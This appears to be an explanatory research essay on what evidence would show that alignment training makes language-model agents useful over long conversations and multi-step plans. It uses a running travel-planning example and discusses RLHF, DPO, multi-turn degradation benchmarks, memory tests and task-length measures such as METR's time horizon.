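# What evidence would show that alignment training makes language-model agents useful in long conversations and multi-step plans

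## What exactly is claimed when alignment training is said to make an agent useful?

Alignment training is the training that developers give a language model after its first, general training to make it do what people want. Its methods include imitating good answers, comparing better answers with worse ones, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Developers say that alignment training makes their models helpful, and they now say the same of agents, which are models that use software tools while working through long conversations or multi-step plans. "Useful" covers several distinct claims here, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported the others.

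Suppose Maria is planning two weeks in Portugal and Spain with her father, and works on the plan with an assistant over five evenings. She has 4,000 euros and fixed dates. Her father cannot walk far, but she doesn't think to mention this until the third evening. We need to know what alignment training rewards before we can ask whether it made the assistant useful to her.

### What each stage of training rewards

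In pretraining, the first stage, developers run trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. This stage does not reward the model for helping anyone. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the result with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with only pretraining, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version with alignment training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

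Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction task but uses requests paired with good answers. Only the answer's tokens count, so training measures how closely the model matches the example. People wrote most of the early examples, but other models now write many of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a fully open family of models, describes using about 2.27 million examples for the smaller reasoning model, with many answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Even when an example is a whole conversation, training measures how closely the model matches the example's turns, regardless of where its own turns would have led.

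Preference training needs a prompt, at least two answers to it and a verdict on which is better. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score $r$. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B on prompt $x$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

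A gap of one point then means that people pick A about 73 percent of the time. Next the assistant model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards high scores. A penalty holds it back from drifting too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $y$ is its answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

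Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, does without the separate reward model. For each pair with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

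Each fraction measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began, so the formula raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. A person doesn't have to choose the preferred answer. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model reasons better.

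Reinforcement learning on task rewards replaces the learned judge with a program that checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on its code. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and checkable rewards teach judgment as tested by a program. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the models' developers chose program checks over RLHF because every prompt in their data had an unambiguous test of correctness, so they could avoid a reward model whose noise might outweigh the signal. Much of Maria's request has no such test. A program can add up her costs and catch two hotels booked for the same night, but it can't tell whether her father will enjoy Lisbon. Some developers therefore use program checks where they exist and a language model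 as judge for general chat.

Training recipes have also become more complex. Lambert describes a recent pattern in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. Lambert's examples are Kimi K3, distilled from nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, distilled from more than ten. In 2026, "alignment training" can therefore include many separate rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as distillation.

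### How a model becomes an agent

A model on its own turns text into text. An agent is a model running in a loop. It reads the situation, acts or replies, sees the result and continues. For example, Maria's assistant reads her message, queries a train timetable, finds that the last train from Faro leaves too early, and suggests she spend the night there instead. A trajectory is the full record of such a run, with every message, action and observation in order.

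The loop needs software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, which includes prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying after an error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The survey also separates three properties that are easy to confuse. A task is long-horizon if it takes many linked decisions. A model has a long context if it can take in a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one session is still available in a later one. Planning Maria's trip is a long-horizon task, and it also needs long-term memory because she spreads it over five evenings. If the plan no longer accounts for her father's bad knee by the fourth evening, the fault may lie in the memory software, which alignment training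 did not change.

### Where the claim came from

The vocabulary goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their idea of helpfulness already went beyond giving a good answer to include asking relevant follow-up questions when information is missing and redirecting a person whose request rests on a mistake. They measured it more narrowly, with a small set of test comparisons and an interface where people chose the better of two replies. They did not claim to have built an assistant with all three qualities.

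*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, made the case for alignment training. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to prompts from a set of 33,000. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts from customers. On new prompts, the contractors preferred the trained model to GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

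That is good evidence that people who read the two replies preferred the trained model's, and the effect was far too large to be noise. But the contractors hadn't written the customers' prompts and didn't use the answers. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a rater's guess at what a customer wanted might be wrong. Only 8.4 percent of the prompts in the ranking data were chat, and each reinforcement learning episode ended after a single reply. Prompting alone also closed part of the gap, since the preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 fell from 85 to 71 percent when the researchers put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.

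Conversations were added to the data soon afterwards. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had people chat with a model about tasks of their own choosing and pick the better of two replies at every turn, about four times per conversation. The judges were now the people asking for help, but they were still judging replies, and they did little checking. They often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, although the instructions told them that lying isn't helpful. Someone like Maria might discover that a hotel link was dead only when she tried to book. In a separate test, people preferred the trained model's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, but Bai and colleagues warned against treating this result as a measure of performance on real-world tasks.

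### Why a better reply need not make a better conversation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent collects reward over a whole run of actions, so a move that lowers reward now can raise it later. As Lambert explains, standard RLHF reduces this to a single step, in which one prompt and one reply make a complete episode and the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) attributes most models' weakness at planning long conversations to this treatment of every task as a single turn. Standard preference datasets also emphasize a single turn. According to *MUSIC* (2025), which concerns reward models for conversations, the two conversations in each pair differ mainly in the final turn.

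Replies that each rate well on their own may not add up to a useful conversation. Suppose Maria writes that she wants two weeks in Portugal and Spain in May. One reply gives her an attractive day-by-day itinerary, and another asks who is travelling and how far everyone can comfortably walk. A rater who sees only these two replies will probably pick the itinerary, but Maria will discard it two evenings later because it doesn't suit her group. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) state the point formally in *COLLABLLM*. Let $R(m_j)$ be the reward for the reply at turn $j$, given the conversation so far, and $R^*$ the reward for the whole conversation, given the person's goal. Then a higher sum $\sum_j R(m_j)$ does not imply a higher $R^*$.

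That is a point of logic, and it doesn't establish how often the two conflict. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) includes a small demonstration with simulated five-turn conversations. One language model played the user and scored each reply, and another scored the user's satisfaction with the whole conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn could make the whole conversation worse, because some harmful replies seemed acceptable when scored individually. The experiment shows that the conflict can arise, but because language models did all the judging, it provides little evidence of how common the conflict is among people.

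Preferences for single replies probably do carry some information about conversations. A thoughtful rater can look ahead and reward the question about walking, and should do so under Askell and colleagues' definition. The people in the study by Bai and colleagues also had to continue the conversation from the reply they chose, which gave them a reason to choose well. But raters still judge a reply before they see its consequences, so *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposes comparing entire conversations. Whether training on such comparisons works better is a separate empirical question.

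### Four claims in one

Usefulness, in the sense that matters to Maria, is the improvement in a person's result, time, effort or later ability that comes from having the agent, compared with a stated alternative. If $Y$ is the outcome one cares about, then

$$\text{usefulness} = Y(\text{with the agent}) - Y(\text{with the alternative}).$$

The second term is easy to forget. Maria's alternative might be a search engine and a guidebook, a human travel agent, or last year's version of the same assistant, and the answer depends on which alternative we compare against. A developer who says that alignment training makes an agent useful over long conversations and plans is making four claims.

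**The agent completes more long tasks.** Suppose the agent gets Maria's whole brief in writing, including the detail about her knee, along with working tools. The claim is that it ends with bookings that fit the dates, the budget and each other more often than the agent it is compared with. Testing this requires a task with many dependent steps, a check on the end state, and repeated attempts, since one good itinerary may be luck.

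**It does so when the agent works with real people.** The real Maria gives her instructions piecemeal. She mentions her knee late, loses interest in Seville, and leaves two of the assistant's questions unanswered. Wu and colleagues treat this as normal because people often start with only a rough idea of what they need. An agent that does well on the written brief may do badly with her, since models tend to score lower when the same instructions arrive over several turns. A language model playing Maria may also be more orderly than she is.

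**Those people end up better off.** Suppose Maria and the assistant do produce a sound itinerary, but she spends nine hours correcting it when she could have made one as good in six hours with a guidebook. The task is complete, but she has lost three hours. Conversely, an agent that completes no more plans than another may still save each person an evening. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with different assistants and recorded both the time they spent and their satisfaction. Those are the right kind of measures, but the study compared assistants only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them was better than working alone.

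**The alignment training is the cause.** Maria's assistant may be better than last year's because the developer pretrained a larger model, connected a booking service or fixed the memory. The prompt could also explain the improvement. Askell and colleagues got much of the behaviour they wanted by putting 14 invented conversations in a pretrained model's prompt. Lambert describes the view that alignment training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but doubts that this holds for the heaviest recent training. Even if the view is right, alignment training can still be the cause of the help Maria gets, provided she would not have got it otherwise. A test of this claim has to change only the alignment training and keep everything else fixed, including the pretrained model, scaffold, tools and prompt.

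The claim must also specify which stage of training it means. Ettinger and colleagues published scores for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 77.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 75.9 after preference training and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 57.6, 62.7 and 64.6 after the same stages. Preference training improved the mathematics score but slightly lowered the instruction-following score, so a single verdict on "alignment training" would hide the effect of each stage. Because these tests consist of separate prompts, they are also weak evidence of how useful an agent would be over five evenings with Maria.

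| Claim | Weakest evidence that would support it | Common substitute that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes more long tasks | A higher success rate than a named comparison agent, over repeated attempts at tasks with many dependent steps and a checked end state | Raters' preference for single replies, or scores on separate questions |
| It does so with real people in the loop | The same comparison with people who bring incomplete goals and may change their minds | Success with simulated users that nobody has compared with real ones |
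| Those people end up better off | A comparison of similar people, some with the agent and some with a stated alternative, on result, time, effort or later ability | Satisfaction ratings, repeat use, or the agent's completion rate |
| The alignment training is the cause | The same pretrained model, scaffold, tools and prompt, with and without the training stage in question, compared on the outcome claimed | A new product beating an old one, or a trained model beating a pretrained model with no helpful prompt |

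## How is help across a long conversation measured?

One way to measure how conversation affects a model's performance is to give it the same task twice, once in a single message and once spread over several turns, and compare the scores. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and much later work either builds on their method or disputes their explanation. In their conversations, another language model simulates the user. The results concern how well models perform when information arrives gradually, and whether simulated users behave like people is a separate question.

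### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Laban and colleagues began with about 600 instructions from benchmarks that already had a way of scoring answers. In one, a school mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he will take to have 60. (He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours.) GPT-4o proposed how to split each instruction into pieces, called shards, and the researchers checked and edited the result. The first shard of the snowball problem contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards give his speed, his target and the melting rate.

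The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, sees all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the exchange. If the assistant asks how fast Jay works, the user can answer. Nobody tells the assistant that more information is coming. Whenever a reply contains a full answer, the software extracts it and scores it with the original benchmark's test. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and the best answer counts. This rule favours the conversation over the single-message version, which allows only one attempt.

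The test covered fifteen models and six kinds of task, with ten runs per instruction and more than 200,000 conversations in total. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. Scores fell by an average of 39 percent in relative terms, but the drop varied a lot by task. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 in mathematics but from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Rewording explains little of the drop, since models kept 95.1 percent of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message.

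Performance fell about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others, and warning the assistant that details might arrive later improved it by only about 1 percent. The drop occurred even in short conversations. In a smaller experiment with two models and 31 complicated instructions, most of it appeared as soon as the researchers split each instruction in two.

### Aptitude and unreliability

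An average can fall because a model has become worse at its best or because it has become erratic. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction $N = 10$ times and computed three numbers from the scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$, each between 0 and 100:

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

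$\bar{P}$ is the average. Aptitude, $A$, is the score a model reaches in its best runs, and unreliability, $U$, is the distance between its best and worst runs. Suppose a model summarizes the same documents ten times from a single message and scores

$$80,\ 80,\ 80,\ 90,\ 90,\ 90,\ 90,\ 100,\ 100,\ 100.$$

The average is 90, aptitude is 100, and unreliability is $100 - 80 = 20$. When the documents arrive over several turns, it scores

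$$20,\ 20,\ 40,\ 50,\ 60,\ 70,\ 80,\ 90,\ 90,\ 90.$$

Now the average is 61 and aptitude is 90, but unreliability is $90 - 20 = 70$, so the user can no longer rely on the model even though it can still do the job nearly as well as before.

In the actual results, aptitude fell by about 16 percent while unreliability rose by 112 percent, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made answers to single messages steadier, but in conversations the gap was still about 30 points at a temperature of zero.

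However, a model can lose little aptitude and still succeed much less often. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so every score on them is 0 or 100. If a model solves one of these instructions in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability on that instruction are both 100. A model could therefore drop from ten successes to three without losing any aptitude. The average is a better guide for someone like Maria, who has the conversation only once.

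The method also leaves out much of what makes real conversations harder or easier. The simulated user has a complete request from the start, always reveals all of it, and never gives up. Laban and colleagues therefore think that real conversations go worse than their simulations, but this is uncertain because a real person can object to a wrong assumption, while the simulated user only reveals the next piece of its request. Real conversations also contain easier turns. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the later messages in real conversations, and the model classified 36.4 percent of them as understandable without anything that came before.

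### Why do the models get lost?

Laban and colleagues blame the models' early replies. Models tend to answer before they have all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that answer after the user supplies the missing facts. An assistant that does this would plan Maria's first itinerary for two fit adults, then keep half the hill walks after she mentions that her father can't walk far.

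Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users say and what they mean. They argue that alignment training rewards a helpful guess over a refusal or another question, so the model guesses what a typical user would want. When the next message doesn't correct the guess, the model takes it as confirmed. They write the chance of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, as

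$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C),$$

where $I$ is what the user wants. The factor $P(R \mid I)$ is the ability to do a clearly stated task, and $P(I \mid C)$ is the ability to work out what the task is. Liu and colleagues place the loss in $P(I \mid C)$. They add that neither larger models nor better training alone can remove it, because the user's words leave out necessary information.

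The proposed remedy is a second model, a "mediator", that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which is all the assistant then answers. On four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7 with the full instruction, 48.5 with the split instruction, and 72.6 with the split instruction and the mediator. The mediator therefore recovers a little over half of the loss. But the rewriting also removes the assistant's earlier replies, so both explanations predict the gain.

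By the last turn in this benchmark, the user has revealed every piece of the instruction, and models do nearly as well with those pieces in one message as with the original instruction. This doesn't fit the stronger claim that the information is missing. Training also seems to help. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for holding back when it can't yet answer raised its score on tasks split across turns from 62.6 to 75.1 percent.

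To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary the assistant's replies and the user's wording independently:

| | User's messages as first given | User's wishes restated together |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier replies kept** | Ordinary split conversation | Recap at the end of the conversation |
| **Earlier replies blanked** | Replay with blanked replies | One complete message |

If the early replies cause the problem, blanking them should help even though the user's words stay the same. A recap should help, even with the bad replies still there, if the problem is working out what the user wants.

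Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished conversations with five models, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the instruction had lowered these models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so blanking the earlier replies recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the effect doesn't come from having less text to read.

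That small average combines large effects in both directions. Blanking raised scores for tool calls by 0.223 and lowered them for code by 0.133, perhaps because earlier code is often worth keeping. Among the pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those reversals are luck, since a model may get a different result when it tries again. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations with one small model, and blanking still did much better than a plain second try.

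Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o on four tasks. It scored 59.1 when the request was split across a conversation, 76.6 when the user also restated everything at the end, and 90.9 when all the pieces came in one message. The final recap favors the model, because it allows an extra attempt and indicates that the earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the single message, so the earlier conversation does some harm.

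I can't confidently put a percentage on each cause, because none of these studies ran all four combinations on the same tasks.

Most of the loss probably comes from the model failing to combine what the user said over several turns. This is closer to Liu and colleagues' view, except that the information is available to the model. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) suggests instead that the model's earlier replies are the main cause, because GPT-4o, acting as the grader, traced 70 to 90 percent of wrong final answers to them. But finding an early mistake in a failed conversation doesn't show that the conversation would have succeeded without it.

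### When the user changes their mind

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests models on conversations in which the user's goal changes, unlike in the split tests, but a program can still check the answer. The researchers place an existing benchmark task at the last turn and construct a history that leads up to it. In that history, the user reveals details, revises them ("Brooklyn" instead of "New York"), and switches from one task to a related one, such as from finding a restaurant to booking it. The main experiment has two changes of each type, over up to seven turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved from a single message and then from the changing conversation.

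| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

The software column has only 50 tasks, so a two-point gap is one task. Three other models scored zero there after the changes. At least for GPT 5.1, this was because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files, so its zero partly reflects the limit.

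Task switches were the hardest change in the mathematics conversations. GPT 5.5 solved 96 percent of the problems when the user only revealed details gradually and 97 percent when the user only revised them, but 87.5 percent when the user switched tasks. In the database conversations, Tack and colleagues also tested restating what the user currently wanted at every turn. When the user switched tasks, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it scored when the request came in a single message. So a model can do somewhat worse after a conversation full of old requests, even when it is given the current one.

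*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made old requests harder to ignore. Its simulated users replace some values and withdraw some constraints, and it includes a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. In the hardest version, Claude Opus 4.7 got 18.4 percent of tasks fully right, compared with 59.2 percent from a single message. The other seven models lost between 34 and 45 percentage points. The changes lowered scores more than the length of the conversation did. The average score was 0.778 for a single message and 0.734 when the user gave the whole request at the start and spent the remaining turns confirming that nothing had changed. It fell to 0.469 when the user changed the request over the same number of turns.

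Newer models seem to lose less performance when the request stays fixed. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, splitting the instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 19.3 points, Grok 4.5's by 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 13.7. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledged concerns that the models in Laban and colleagues' award-winning paper were dated, but judged that its conclusions still applied. The later results mostly support those conclusions, though none of these studies includes a model as recent as GPT 6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon.

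Neither changing-intent test measures how the agent influences the user's change of mind, because both fix the final request before the conversation starts. A real user like Maria may drop Seville because the assistant showed her how long the train takes. That could be the most useful thing the assistant did in the conversation, but it could not raise the assistant's score on either test.

### Keeping to instructions over many turns

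A final answer also says little about the smaller lapses that make a long chat tiresome. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, test four categories:

- **Instruction retention:** the model still follows an instruction from the start of the chat, such as giving all prices in euros.
- **Inference memory:** it uses an earlier detail when a later request depends on it without mentioning it. If Maria asks for a hotel in a hilly part of Lisbon, her father's walking matters.
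- **Reliable versioned editing:** it revises a text through several rounds without mixing up the versions.
- **Self-coherence:** it doesn't contradict its own earlier replies without good reason, for example just to agree with the user.

The model being tested receives a prepared conversation and writes the next reply. An LLM judge (a language model acting as grader) checks that reply against criteria for that conversation. According to Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, models drafted the conversations and people edited them. The team kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed on it. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch, when the best model scored 41.4 percent.

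Scale Labs now lists GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70 and Muse Spark at 75.52, with margins of error of four to five points that leave their order uncertain. The rise since launch is hard to interpret because Scale Labs has revised the test items and the grading. The best score right after that revision was 65.67, so there has been substantial progress since then. Because the earlier turns are already written, the test can't show whether a model would have led the conversation in a better direction or caused the confusion itself.

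Other tests don't fix the length of the conversation in advance. *One Battle After Another* (2025) describes a test that continues until a patience score reaches zero. The score starts at its maximum, drops by one each time the model fails to follow instructions, and returns to the maximum after a success. If the maximum is three, a model that fails twice and then succeeds has its score restored to three, although a person would probably remember the two failures.

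*SEQUOR* (2026) uses 50-turn conversations with changing constraints, and the model gets no feedback or chance to revise. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) has 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns, including cases where the model should hold off acting. Its strict score counts a response only if it meets every requirement, which is sensible because an itinerary with one wrong date may be useless. GPT-5.5 ranked first among 22 model configurations.

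These tests count an agent as successful if it follows instructions. If Maria asks for the cheapest room every night, an agent can pass by booking her father a room on the fourth floor of a building without a lift, even though a good travel agent would point out the problem.

### Memory across sessions

Helping Maria over five evenings also requires long-term memory. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether chat assistants can find a fact in past sessions, combine facts from several sessions, reason about time, notice that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. It has 500 questions. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) uses a version in which each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of chat history.

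LoCoMo, another common test, is much smaller. According to *MemMark* (2026), the released set has ten conversations, which average about 27 sessions but only 16,600 tokens each. A current model can read a whole conversation at once, without any memory system. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses which find that as models become able to read more text at once, scores on memory tests increasingly reflect the model's reasoning rather than the quality of the memory software.

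Scores also depend on which questions a study counts. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions in five categories, one of which contains questions with no valid answer, where a good assistant should say that it doesn't know. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports results only on the 1,540 questions in the other four categories. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* also drops the unanswerable questions, because most of the methods it compares don't support them. Such scores would not penalize an assistant for inventing a hotel preference that Maria never expressed.

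Most of these tests use questions that directly request a particular fact. But when the assistant compares two hotels for Maria on the fourth evening, it has to remember unprompted how far her father can walk. PersonaMem, which *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) uses, comes closer to testing this with 589 questions about personalization, but it still scores answers rather than a finished plan. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) instead scores professional tasks, and each agent's software selects what to keep from earlier work. An equivalent test of Maria's assistant would check on the fifth evening whether the bookings suit her father and how often she had to repeat herself to get them.

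## How is the ability to plan and carry out many steps measured?

Maria's assistant may remember how far her father can walk and still spoil the trip by booking the Faro hotel for the wrong night and arranging the next three days around that booking. An agent can make such a mistake at many points in a long plan, so even a very reliable one may often fail to complete the plan.

### Small errors over many steps

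Suppose a plan has $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The chance of success is then

$$P = p^n.$$

A plan of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and about 90 percent of the time if each step is 99.9 percent reliable. The chance of success falls to one half after roughly $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, where $p$ is the reliability per step, which gives 69 steps in the first case and 693 in the second. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete plans about ten times longer at the same success rate, but raises its score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

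Real steps are rarely independent. Without that assumption, the chance of success is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ is right} \mid \text{all earlier steps were right}).$$

At the same average accuracy per step, an agent completes more plans if its mistakes cluster in certain runs. Suppose it makes no mistakes on the easy half of the plans and gets 98 percent of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99 percent per step, but it completes about 57 percent of the 100-step plans.

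An agent completes fewer plans if it becomes less reliable as a run goes on. For example, it might get 99 percent of steps right in short tests and in the first 50 steps of a 100-step plan, but only 97 percent in the last 50, once its record of the work has grown long. It would then complete about 13 percent of such plans.

The formula also assumes that every mistake makes the plan fail. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 99.5 percent per step and it completes about 61 percent of the plans. Mistakes are harder to repair when later steps build on them, as with the Faro booking. The actual completion rate could therefore be higher or lower than 37 percent. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, so for now researchers have to measure it on tasks of different lengths.

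### Measuring length without reference to an agent

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that defines a task's length by the task alone. It doesn't use the number of actions an agent takes, because a clumsy agent takes more actions to do the same task. For example, an agent that needs 50 actions to get past one simple obstacle is failing at a short task.

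Its main measure is the intrinsic horizon, $H^*$, the fewest effective actions an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) would need to finish the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has an intrinsic horizon of 8, including actions such as searching, filtering by price and checking out, however many actions a particular agent takes. The second measure, compositional depth, $s$, counts the decision points or nested sub-goals along the most complicated path through the task. A plain sequence has a depth of 1, while an instruction to do B if A holds, otherwise do C, and then merge the results has a depth of 3.

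Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into an existing task, so that

$$H^*_{\text{depth}}(s) = H^*_{\text{base}} + \Delta(s),$$

where $\Delta(s)$ grows with $s$. For Maria's assistant, this could mean checking that each hotel has a lift before booking it. Breadth extension combines $s$ separate tasks into one:

$$H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s).$$

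The last term covers the extra work of keeping track of several goals. For instance, an assistant that also plans a trip for Maria's cousin in the same session has to check that it hasn't swapped the two sets of dates.

The experiment used more than 700 tasks and produced over 3,100 trajectories in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot arm. The researchers used depth extension for operating systems and databases, and breadth extension for websites and the robot arm. They plotted the success of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet at each level of extension, averaged over three runs. Success held steady or declined gently before dropping sharply. On websites the drop came after very little lengthening, while in operating systems and databases the agents performed moderately well for longer. Except in the robot tasks, the gap between the two models mostly closed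 after the drop because both failed nearly every task.

A constant error rate per step would instead produce the steepest losses at the start. The sharp drop could mean that agents become less reliable as tasks grow. It could also mean that the later levels add more actions than the earlier ones, since the design requires only that $H^*$ rise with $s$, not by how much. Plotting success against $H^*$ would help distinguish these explanations. A level also means something different in each domain, so the results don't show that websites are harder than databases at equal length.

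Wang and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory errors come to dominate as tasks get longer. A language model sorted the failed runs into seven categories, and 72.5 percent of failures fell into the group that includes bad sub-plans, misread instructions and mistakes carried forward. But the published breakdown is by domain, not length, so it doesn't show this shift. Showing it would require the same breakdown at every length, and preferably step-by-step labels for the mistakes.

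The definition of length will probably stay useful longer than the results, because both plotted models are well behind current ones. But the definition is hard to apply to Maria's trip, because Wang and colleagues get $H^*$ from expert demonstrations, solvers or formal specifications, and nobody has an optimal policy for planning two weeks in Portugal and Spain.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half of the time. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, most of them in software and research engineering, and then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

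$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's formula, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the formula gives one half. The 80 percent horizon is the point on the same curve where the model succeeds four times out of five, and it is always shorter:

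$$h_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}.$$

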